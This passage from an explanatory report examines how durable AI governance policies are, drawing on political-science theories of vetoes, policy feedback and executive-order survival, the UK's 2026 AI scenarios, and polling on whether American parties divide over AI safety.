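That finding is better evidence of what people in AI development and governance expected from a Republican president than of what one would do. The players invented the presidents' decisions, and in at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in those fields or were training to. Players portrayed Republican presidents in widely varying ways, and even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The evidence is also weaker because the three facilitators whose recollections the paper reports had helped to design the game and completed a written record for only 17 games. Chinese teams acted more consistently, probably in part because only the American side had elections under the rules.

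Policy could also change course without an election. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the attention American, British and European governments had given to AI risk since ChatGPT "may not continue indefinitely". They thought governments might become complacent after acting and return to the subject only after a "warning shot", meaning an accident that shows how serious the danger is. This pattern resembles Downs's cycle. The limit of two actions per turn encourages it, since a team that uses one on AI safety has only one left for everything else.

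Their paper appeared in October 2024, a month before the American election. They were right that the federal government's attention to AI risk might not last. But Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's order, so complacency does not explain the revocation. The election rule in their game is closer to what happened.

They also found that most players overlooked path dependence, the way earlier choices change the difficulty or likelihood of later ones. Players showed little awareness that their policies would affect the choices open to governments by the time the most powerful systems arrived. So allowing policy to change direction in a game is not enough to make people consider the lasting effects of each change.

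Governance can be reversed in Intelligence Rising. The British set mostly omits it, which is a fault, but neither exercise assumes that rules only tighten or only loosen. Two exercises are too few to establish how common that assumption was before 2025.

### The UK's 2026 revision

In the introduction to *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, the British government's GO-Science says that American AI policy has shifted from prioritising safety to a more "growth-first" and unregulated approach aimed at global leadership. It also cites estimates from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that the length of software task leading models can complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. American federal policy loosened in 2025 even as AI became more capable, which suggests that greater capability does not reliably lead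 to stricter rules.

GO-Science's one-sentence account of American policy omits state policy, such as the rules California was adding, and a change of course within the Trump administration. But it does record that a major government had changed direction since the first set of scenarios.

That change did not lead to a new uncertainty. GO-Science reviewed the five uncertainties from 2023, decided they still captured the main ones about AI, and made small adjustments after peer review. It separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use AI, making six in total. It also moved constraints on AI development, such as shortages of computing power and data, under capability, and renamed "Safety" as "Security".

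Some of the scales changed more than this list suggests. At the bottom of the 2023 scale for global cooperation, countries' regulations diverged. The bottom of the new scale describes rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains and doesn't mention regulation, although countries at the top still agree on shared governance standards. The old safety scale covered biased decisions and whether a model's values were widely accepted. The new security scale covers human control, malfunctions and malicious use.

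GO-Science again leaves out British policy so that officials can test their own. In one of the new scenarios, Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, which makes some organisations reluctant to use it. GO-Science does not say whether the campaign also changes any law.

Adding a seventh uncertainty for American policy would not have been enough to represent a reversal, because each scale records only a position in 2030. GO-Science does say that the real future could move from one scenario into another. In Augmented Growth, for instance, allies agree on shared safety standards, while in Take-Off an arms race between the United States and China pushes safety aside. If the world moved from the first to the second before 2030, the final scores would show only the arms race.

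## Why some policies last and others are repealed

Durability, the chance that a policy survives a given period or change of government, varies widely. Trump ended Biden's AI reporting requirement in a day, while the Defense Production Act, the law it relied on, has lasted since 1950. Political scientists explain such differences by how many people must agree to a change, who gains from keeping the policy, how its designers protected it, and how suddenly public attention can shift.

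### Who must agree to a change

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as any person or body whose consent is necessary to change a policy. Tsebelis argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart, because fewer changes suit all of them. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) develops a similar idea for the US Congress. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of its 100 votes, so a party with 53 seats has to win over seven other senators. The last senator it needs is a pivot, whose preferences can matter more than those of the party's leaders.

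Suppose the strictness of a law on AI developers can range from 0 (no rules) to 10. A party that wants level 3 wins the presidency, the House and 53 Senate seats, and the sixtieth senator, whose vote it needs, prefers level 6. Politicians support any bill that is at least as close to their preferred level as the existing law is, and the party proposes the bill it likes best among those that can pass. If the existing law is at level q, above 6, the sixtieth senator will accept nothing looser than 12 − q, which is as far below 6 as q is above it.

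| Existing level | Loosest level the sixtieth senator accepts | New level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Laws between levels 3 and 6 stay as they are, because any change the party prefers is worse for the sixtieth senator, and vice versa. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. The party can loosen laws above 6, and the stricter the law, the more the party can loosen it. It would also tighten a law at level 1.

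Even a successful cut may not fully reverse a policy. If the law at level 7 had replaced one at level 1, moving it to 5 would undo only a third of the original change. An election also matters less than it seems to unless it moves the pivot. If the party won enough new seats that the sixtieth senator preferred 4, it could move a law from 5 to 3. Real bargaining is messier because senators trade votes across issues and some budget bills need only a simple majority.

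A president can change an earlier executive order without sixty votes in the Senate. If the order is at level 5, the president can move it to 3 alone, and Congress will struggle to pass a law moving it back. *Between Two Fires*, a study of when presidents alter executive orders, describes this as an opportunity that grows as the gridlock interval widens. But in its data for 1955 to 2013, presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval.

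Gridlock can also keep an unpopular order in force. In 2001 President George W. Bush issued an executive order that gave former presidents more power to withhold their official papers. *Reversing Executive Action* recounts that attempts to undo the order through Congress and the courts failed, and that it lasted eight years, until another executive order repealed it.

### Who defends a policy once it exists

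A policy can change politics in ways that make it harder to repeal, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. The standard American example is Social Security, whose tens of millions of pensioners would punish a politician who tried to abolish it. Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), argues that many political arrangements become more attractive the longer people use them. People spend the money and effort to set up an arrangement only once, learn how it works and make plans that depend on it.

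Companies burdened by a rule may oppose it less once they have paid to comply. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $10 million to set up and $1 million a year to follow. Before the rule passes, blocking it would save the developer $15 million over five years. Once the developer has paid the setup cost, repeal would save it only $5 million over the next five years, and it might prefer to keep a rule that newer rivals must also pay to follow.

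Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms after they pass. Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978, and the airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, so few of them could gain from restoring the old system. In 1986 Congress removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. That reform created no comparable group of defenders, and later Congresses restored many of the breaks.

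Executive orders can also gain defenders. *Persistent Unilateral Action* formally models an interest group that is too weak to win a law and relies on a sympathetic president to act alone. In the model, the president's action gradually softens the opposition. For example, an order that paid for independent tests of AI models might create testing firms that lobbied to keep it. Such support takes time to build, and Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months.

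Policies that provide benefits can still be repealed. Scheffler (2024) examined the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. These are provisions that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back. Some disappeared before they took effect, and some with remarkably little public attention. Scheffler attributes this partly to a trade-off between passing the law and making it hard to undo. Colorado's duty of care fits the pattern because legislators removed it before it had benefited any consumer. Delaying a duty's start date can make the duty easier to reverse.

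### Protecting a policy from successors

Politicians who expect to lose power have a reason to make their policies hard to undo. Scholars of bureaucracy call this insulation. Politicians can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, fund the agency outside the annual budget, or write detailed instructions into a statute. Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) describes two drawbacks. An agency that successors cannot easily control is also hard for its creators to control. And if the creators need opponents' votes, the opponents can bargain for a design that makes the agency work badly.

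In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), Rui de Figueiredo concludes that groups that seldom win elections are the most likely to accept the costs of insulating their policies, since they cannot count on returning to power to undo their opponents' changes.

The less time a party expects to spend in office, the more reason it has to insulate its policies from repeal. Suppose an ordinary policy is worth 10 points a year to a party while it governs and nothing while its rivals do. An insulated version is worth only 6 points a year because its design is rigid, but it lasts whoever is in office. A party that expects to govern 30 per cent of the time averages 3 points a year from the ordinary policy, so it should choose the insulated one. A party that expects to govern 80 per cent of the time averages 8 points, so it should choose the ordinary one. The two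 versions are worth the same to a party that expects to govern 60 per cent of the time.

A government may want to insulate a policy from repeal but lack the votes to do so. After Democrats lost the House in 2022, a statute on frontier models would have needed Republican votes. Biden could issue an executive order without them, but it offered almost no protection against a Republican president.

### Long stability and sudden change

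Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes American policy as a "punctuated equilibrium", in which long stable periods are broken by rapid change. Most of the time, a small group of officials, legislators and companies runs each area of policy while the public pays little attention. This arrangement lasts as long as others accept the group's account of the issue. Policy can change very fast when critics change how people see the issue and take it to a new arena, such as a court or another committee.

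Nuclear power is one of their main examples. After the Second World War a single commission both promoted and regulated civilian reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Support was broad, and discussion focused on energy. From the late 1960s critics drew attention to accidents and waste, and pressed their case through the courts and state governments. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee three years later.

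Policy reversals tend to cluster, so spreading the risk of reversal evenly over a scenario can mislead. An average of one reversal per decade could include nine quiet years followed by several reversals within months. Punctuated equilibrium theory explains why changes cluster, but it is much better at describing a burst after the event than at predicting when the next one will come.

### What the survival studies found

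Researchers who measure durability usually estimate a hazard rate. This is the chance that a policy ends in a given period, provided it has survived until then:

h(t) = policies that end in year t / policies still in force at the start of year t

If 200 programmes are in force on 1 January and 9 end during the year, the hazard rate is 9 / 200, or 4.5 per cent.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, estimated how likely American federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 were to end or change form in a given year. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik summarised the result as a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year during a programme's first decade. At 4.5 per cent a year, (1 − 0.045)^10, or 63 per cent, of programmes would get through ten years unchanged. If the rate stayed there, 40 per cent would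 get through twenty years. If it fell to 1 per cent after the first decade, 57 per cent would. Two policies with the same annual risk today can therefore have quite different prospects, and a young policy is usually at greater risk than an old one. The study also found that programmes were more likely to end once the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were created.

The main study of why executive orders last or are revoked is Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017). She applied survival analysis, a set of methods for relating the hazard rate to a policy's circumstances, to orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found support for her theory that revocation depends on both fixed features of each order and later changes in the political climate.

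A later study weakened part of that support. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data, including 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president, and extended the record to 2021. When they reran the models, most of the estimated political effects changed size or direction depending on which other variables they included. The most consistent effect was that of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it. They also found that about 23 per cent of the revocations in the original data came from a single 1986 order, in which President Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 old orders that his White House called "obsolete or inactive". Few of those cancellations changed any policy.

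Lowande and Poznansky then checked whether a president revoked each of 6,373 non-ceremonial orders during the next full presidential term. On average, 11 per cent were revoked. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the order dated from a period of unified government (one party holding both the presidency and Congress).

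The kind of action the president ordered had the largest effect on whether an order lasted. Orders that sold, moved, altered or set aside government property or staff were 6.6 points less likely to end in the next term, since a successor cannot easily buy back land or undo the release of a secret. The researchers identified these orders partly by phrases in their titles and partly by reading them, and two coders agreed on 88.5 per cent of a test sample. Most executive orders were of this kind until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has been since the Reagan years.

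Biden's reporting duty was easy to reverse because it had an effect only while officials enforced it. The next president also came from the other party. Those two facts would have put the duty at above-average risk of repeal, though still well below even odds. The averages leave out the most important factor, Trump's public promise to revoke the order. The past may also be a poor guide to the present. *Between Two Fires* counts 25 Clinton orders that Bush revoked in his first year, 9 Bush orders that Barack Obama revoked in 2009, and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017. On his first day in 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda.

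In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend significant laws made by diverse coalitions than those made by strong, unified ones. Executive orders tend to follow the opposite pattern, with those issued under unified government slightly less durable.

The two results can both be right. A unified majority can write protections into a statute that a later majority will struggle to remove, while a president under unified government can sign a more partisan order that the next president can cancel alone. The studies also measure different things, because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) instead examines repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006, which is closer to reversal as defined earlier.

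### How durable AI policies are likely to be

AzPHA's *Public Health Policies Have a Shelf Life* (2026), written by an Arizona public-health association, ranks federal statutes as the hardest to reverse, followed by agency rules and then executive orders. To remove a rule, an agency has to propose a new one, take comments, document its reasons and defend the result in court, which takes months or years. The table extends the ranking to other instruments that governments and companies use for AI. The reversal speeds are rough estimates based on each instrument's procedure, except where a case supplies a date.

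| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast | Who would defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any later president; Congress by statute; courts | A day | Officials who run programmes under it |
| Agency guidance | The agency, often on White House instructions | Days to months | Agency staff, and companies that follow the guidance |
| Agency rule | The agency, through a new rule; Congress; courts | Months to years | Companies that have paid to comply, and groups that can sue |
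| State law | The legislature and governor; courts; Congress through preemption | Weeks to a year or more | Sponsors, consumer groups, the state attorney general |
| Federal law | Congress and the president, or two thirds of both houses; courts | Usually years | Agencies, funded programmes, congressional committees |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and member governments, on a Commission proposal; the EU's court | Usually a year or more | The Commission, national regulators, companies that already comply |
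| Voluntary accord | Any signatory, for itself | At once | Campaigners and customers, who cannot enforce it |

Thrower stresses in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that courts, not only presidents, can undo executive orders. Commerce's proposed reporting rule shows the difference between the first and third rows. If officials had completed the rule before Trump took office, removing it would have required another rule or action by Congress. Because they had only proposed it, there was nothing to repeal.

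The table shows how quickly someone could undo a policy, not how long the policy will last. Colorado replaced its AI Act within two weeks of the new bill's introduction, whereas Bush's order on presidential papers lasted eight years. Some orders change repeatedly. Reagan barred foreign organisations that provide abortions from receiving American aid, and every change of party in the White House since then has reversed that policy. A scenario writer could therefore reasonably predict its direction from the winner of an election. AI policy does not yet have a long enough record to support that kind of prediction.

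### Where these theories fit AI poorly

Governments have had binding rules for frontier models for only a few years. The survival studies cover federal programmes, executive orders and major laws on every subject, and many of those policies spend money or run services, unlike a duty to report a training run. Nobody has measured the hazard rate for such a duty, so applying a 4.5 per cent annual rate to it would be falsely precise.

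Safety rules also have few organised beneficiaries. When a rule prevents an accident, the people it protects never learn that they needed it, while the few companies that must comply know exactly what it costs them. Government contracts and subsidies for data centres are harder to repeal because they give particular companies money that they will fight to keep. Policy feedback could therefore preserve support for AI development more reliably than restrictions on it, even in a country whose voters want both.

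Government bodies may outlast the rules they were set up to support. Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that new AI institutions would be difficult to change once established, and that early choices would constrain or encourage later ones. She also noted that governments facing an unexpected event often turn to the institutions they already have. The US AI Safety Institute's survival as CAISI fits her argument, but it is weak evidence because it is only one agency, and its name and leadership can change with each administration.

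A rule can also last too long, because the same pivots that stop a new majority from repealing a law can stop anyone from updating it. Galvin and Hacker call the resulting drift a ubiquitous form of policy change in the gridlock-prone American system, and argue that, like new policies, it has political effects of its own.

The earlier example shows how far drift might go. Suppose the law is at level 5, and advances in AI reduce its real strictness to 4 without any change to its text. The sixtieth senator would like to restore it, but the majority, which wants 3, would refuse. Both sides would agree to tighten the law only after its real strictness fell below 3, a loss of more than 40 per cent. A scenario that records this law as "still in force in 2030" would be accurate, but readers would learn very little from it about what developers have to do.

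### Sunset clauses

One remedy for obsolete rules is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, argues in *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* that Congress rarely evaluates many federal programmes and often funds them after their legal authorisation has run out. It supports a bipartisan commission that would recommend whether to continue, reorganise or eliminate each one. Regular review is attractive for AI, where a computing threshold might be out of date within three years. Legislators who doubt a rule may also be more willing to vote for it if they know it will end.

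The problem with a sunset clause is that it changes what happens when politicians disagree. In the earlier example, the law is at level 5, the majority wants 3, and the sixtieth senator prefers 6. Without a sunset clause, the law stays at 5. If the law is about to expire and leave no rules (level 0), the majority can offer a new law at 3, and the senator will accept because 3 is closer to 6 than 0 is. A majority that wanted no rules could let the law expire without holding a vote. Whoever controls the legislature on the expiry date therefore gains an advantage, and nobody drafting the law can know who that will be.

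Congress has let some laws with expiry dates lapse and has extended others. It banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years and let the ban lapse in 2004. But it has renewed the Defense Production Act, much of which carries expiry dates, dozens of times, and it made permanent most of the 2001 tax cuts, which had been due to end. Those tax cuts had millions of beneficiaries, and the Defense Production Act has the support of the defence establishment. An AI reporting duty has no comparable group behind it, so its chances of renewal would probably be closer to those of the weapons ban.

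A lapse of this kind would not count as a reversal under the earlier definition, because nobody makes a decision on the day the law ends. Companies would notice little difference between a lapse and a reversal, so a scenario writer should give the expiry date the same attention as a scheduled election. Legislators who want regular review without the risk of a lapse can require a regulator to reassess the rule every two or three years and let it update technical thresholds, while keeping the duty in force until they vote to remove it.

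## Whether AI safety divides the American parties

Whether the next Democratic president would restore Biden's order, and the next Republican cancel it again, depends on how much the two parties disagree about AI safety. Partisan sorting is the alignment of positions on an issue with party membership. Abortion is a well-sorted issue, which helps explain why presidents have repeatedly cancelled and restored Reagan's rule on foreign aid.

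Sorting differs from polarisation, in which positions move further apart. Suppose each party has 100 voters, half of whom want AI rules at a strictness of 4 and half at 6. If all the Democrats come to want 6 and all the Republicans 4, the parties have sorted, although the electorate still has 100 people at each level. If half of each party moves to 2 and the other half to 8, opinion has polarised, but the parties are still identical. Cue-taking, in which voters adopt the positions of leaders they already support, can produce either result. For example, a Republican with no view on reporting duties might come to oppose them because Trump does.

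If Democrats and Republicans have taken opposing sides on AI safety, policy should swing when control of government changes. If each party is split internally, a new government might keep its predecessor's rules, and a governor might veto a bill from their own party, as Newsom did. Today's polls are a weaker guide to either outcome because voters may change their minds once their leaders take a clear position.

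### What voters want

Republican and Democratic voters are about equally worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. The gap closed partly because the Democratic figure rose from 46 per cent in 2023, as Mahoning Matters reports.

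Most Americans also want AI rules. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Gallup finding that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. Support this high limits how far the parties can differ. If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 45 per cent of adults, at least 56 per cent of that group must have agreed, even if everyone else did.

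Pollsters asked more specific questions in 2026. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours tighter rules, ran two of the polls below. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* describe them. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters taken in mid-September. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia taken in October. The other figures come from national surveys reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

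| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI industry needs guardrails to remain safe | Tech.co | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | 21 |
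| Government has done too little about AI | ScienceBlog | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The partisan gap tends to be small when pollsters ask about safety as a goal and larger when they ask about the government's role. The surveys differ in wording and sample, so small differences between rows mean little. But at least about half of Republicans took the pro-regulation or cautious side in every row except the last, which measures opinion of Trump as much as opinion of AI policy.

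In *Trump and AI*, 28 per cent of Republicans thought Trump put safety first, while 42 per cent thought he put innovation first. Many Republicans want something different from what they think the president wants, so they have not simply adopted his priorities. Yet 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 18 per cent disapproved, with the rest unsure, which suggests that few hold the difference against him and that they are not putting much pressure on him.

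Questions about trust in the government are a poor measure of partisan sorting. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Tech Brew (2025). About a third of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the parties have switched positions on American regulators. Respondents may well have been thinking of whoever was in office, and a Democrat who distrusts Trump to regulate AI may still want it regulated.

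### What officials and legislators want

Officeholders differ more by party. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, but this change was not statistically significant in their regression, so it may be due to chance.

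They also found that party mattered more for policy than for expectations. On a five-point scale of support for regulation, Democrats scored about 0.73 points higher than Republicans in their model. Of the questions about AI's likely effects, only those on physical health and quality of life showed a significant party difference, and those gaps were about half as large. Republicans were more pessimistic on both. So officials from the two parties can expect similar harm from AI and still disagree about whether government should regulate it.

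The second survey took place months before Biden signed his order and Trump promised to repeal it. It shows that Republican officials could become more supportive of regulation before their party's leaders had taken a strong position, but not whether that support lasted.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislative offices conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five per cent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the offices contacted replied, so the exact figures are unreliable.

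Votes are better evidence of what legislators will do than surveys are. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022, with more than 1,700 individual votes. It separates bills that protected consumers, for example against discrimination by an algorithm, from other AI bills, many of which promoted economic growth. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for the consumer bills, and votes on the rest followed no clear party pattern. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period, dividing the parties less than votes on other subjects at first and more by the final year.

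Even on the consumer bills, the model estimates that a Republican has an 84 per cent chance of voting yes, compared with 99.8 per cent for a Democrat. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, and many bills that divided the parties may never have reached one. The votes were also cast before nearly all the legislation on frontier models.

### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Republican leaders tried to preempt state AI laws, which left Republicans in Congress and the states to choose between following the White House and defending state regulation. Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, at first included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its backers later cut this to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. More than 260 state legislators objected to the moratorium, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of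 AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. If the issue had split the Senate along party lines, the Republican majority would have voted to keep it too. But the margin overstates Republican opposition. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it, although he still supported preemption. Senators often join the winning side once the result is clear, so the vote shows that the moratorium lacked enough support to pass, but not how many senators opposed the idea.

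Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in November 2025 that Republican leaders were trying to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. Trump backed the attempt and called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones. It also failed, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), the order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also made some broadband funding conditional on states avoiding such laws. It exempted child safety, data-centre zoning and states' own purchases of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so companies still had to obey the laws Trump objected to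 unless a court or Congress intervened.

The clearest clash came in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, introduced House Bill 286. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. It would have applied to companies that used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as in Biden's order. A House committee passed it unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate, calling it "an unfixable bill", and the Senate did not pass the bill.

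Republicans elsewhere were also divided. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said states should keep the power to regulate AI. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted parents to control their children's access to companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a relationship with the user, but the Republican-controlled state House refused to take up his bill. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Daniel Perez, cited Trump's view that AI regulation belonged to the federal government.

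According to Levy, the White House had shown no sign by mid-June of carrying out its threats to sue states or withhold money, although the Justice Department had by then gone to court over Colorado's AI Act. States kept passing AI laws, and Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new ones by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. They came from 29 states, down from 39. At least one had passed in 61 per cent of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and in 69 per cent of those where Democrats did. Eight Republican states and six Democratic ones enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products.

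The chatbot laws are weaker evidence of Republican independence than they look, because Trump had exempted child safety from his order. Fiefia's bill was a better test of that independence because the White House opposed it outright, and Republican senators in Utah let it die. In Illinois, legislators from both parties voted almost unanimously for a bill that requires independent audits of frontier developers. But Democrats control the Illinois legislature, so Republicans could not have stopped it.

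Preemption is also an imperfect test of views on safety. In March 2026, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that would preempt state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and impose a duty of care on developers of high-risk systems. Senators could vote for it because they want less regulation or because they want safety rules to come from the federal government.

### The case that sorting is under way

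Rules that bind AI companies come mostly from Democratic states. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 regulated developers or the organisations that deploy their systems. Twelve states passed those 33 laws, and only a few of the twelve were Republican. Frontier-model laws are even more one-sided. California and New York enacted them in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed one in 2026, but no Republican state had enacted one by July 2026. The parties may therefore differ in which AI laws they pass, even if they pass them at a similar rate.

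Jacobson and colleagues' case studies suggest that a new issue becomes partisan when it involves a subject, such as race, on which the parties already disagree. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed that courts should use software to assess defendants before trial only if it was shown to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. Legislators dropped that requirement but kept one that opened the software to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. Two years later in Colorado, a bill against racial discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

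Party leaders have been trying to tie AI to existing disputes. In an early example, the Republican platform attacked Biden's AI order as left-wing. In his November 2025 post supporting preemption, Trump complained of "Woke AI" and warned that China would catch up. The argument about China may be the more effective one. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but many, particularly Trump's voters, also wanted to stay ahead of other countries. Fox News (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters in which about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international agreement on frontier models could therefore divide voters who agree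 on domestic safety rules.

Voters broadly agree today, but they could still divide along party lines later. Most people have no settled view on computing thresholds or independent audits, and party leaders may give them one. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on polarised issues, people tend to follow their own party's leaders and pay less attention to the substance of arguments.

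### The case that AI still cuts across the parties

The other side can point out that Republican leaders have spent more than two years attacking AI regulation without turning most of their voters against it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), an April survey by Change Research, found that more Republicans favoured stricter AI rules than opposed them, even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Republicans were still more opposed than Democrats or independents.

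Many of the sharpest disputes have also been within parties. Newsom vetoed a Democratic bill, and Polis pressed fellow Democrats to weaken Colorado's law. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes a split among Republicans between Trump's technology advisers and populists who worry about jobs and children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, opposed the moratorium as a violation of states' rights. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose preemption.

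Neither party has a secure lead on the issue. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. When voters do not associate an issue with a party, politicians from either party can take it up with less risk of seeming disloyal.

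The arguments for and against a partisan divide are partly about different questions. Voters have barely divided by party on whether AI should be safe, and legislators of both parties will restrict chatbots for children. There are stronger signs of a divide over binding duties for frontier developers, but they come mainly from which states have passed laws and from Trump's resistance. Few Republican legislators have had to cast a vote that could decide the matter, so a Republican who admires the California model may never have had the chance to support it.

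### What each case implies for a scenario

Suppose each party has an even chance of winning the presidency in 2028, and a scenario writer wants to estimate the probability that federal reporting requirements for frontier developers will be in force in 2030. The figures below are invented.

| Assumption | If a Democrat wins | If a Republican wins | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties have sorted | 90% | 10% | 50% |
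| Opinion cuts across the parties | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The overall probability is the same in both rows, so a forecast that gave only that number would hide the difference between them. If the parties have sorted on AI safety, the winner's party changes the probability by 80 percentage points, so the writer should branch the scenario at the election. If opinion cuts across party lines, the election changes it by only 20 points, and the writer should give more attention to events that could move both parties, such as a serious accident, or to a dispute within the governing party.

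Even if the parties sorted on AI safety, not every policy would swing. If Democrats govern California and Republicans govern Texas throughout the period, the two states could have stable but quite different rules. A scenario might also have chatbot rules for children stay in place whoever wins, while frontier-model duties and international agreements depend on the election.

The best test would be a recorded vote in Congress on a bill that imposes binding duties on frontier developers, has no preemption clause and is opposed by the president. The parties would have divided if 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans voted for it, but not if the figures were 80 and 50 per cent. Republican votes for a bill that a Republican president supported would be weaker evidence, because members might be following him. Until Congress holds such a vote, the closest substitute would be a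 Republican state legislature's decision on whether to pass something like Fiefia's bill despite White House objections.

The best test of whether voters take their views on AI safety from party leaders would be a panel survey, in which pollsters asked the same people the same question before and after Trump changed his position on it. If Republicans moved with him and Democrats did not, Republicans' current support for regulation would be a poor basis for a forecast to 2030.

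## Elections and changes of leader as branch points in scenarios

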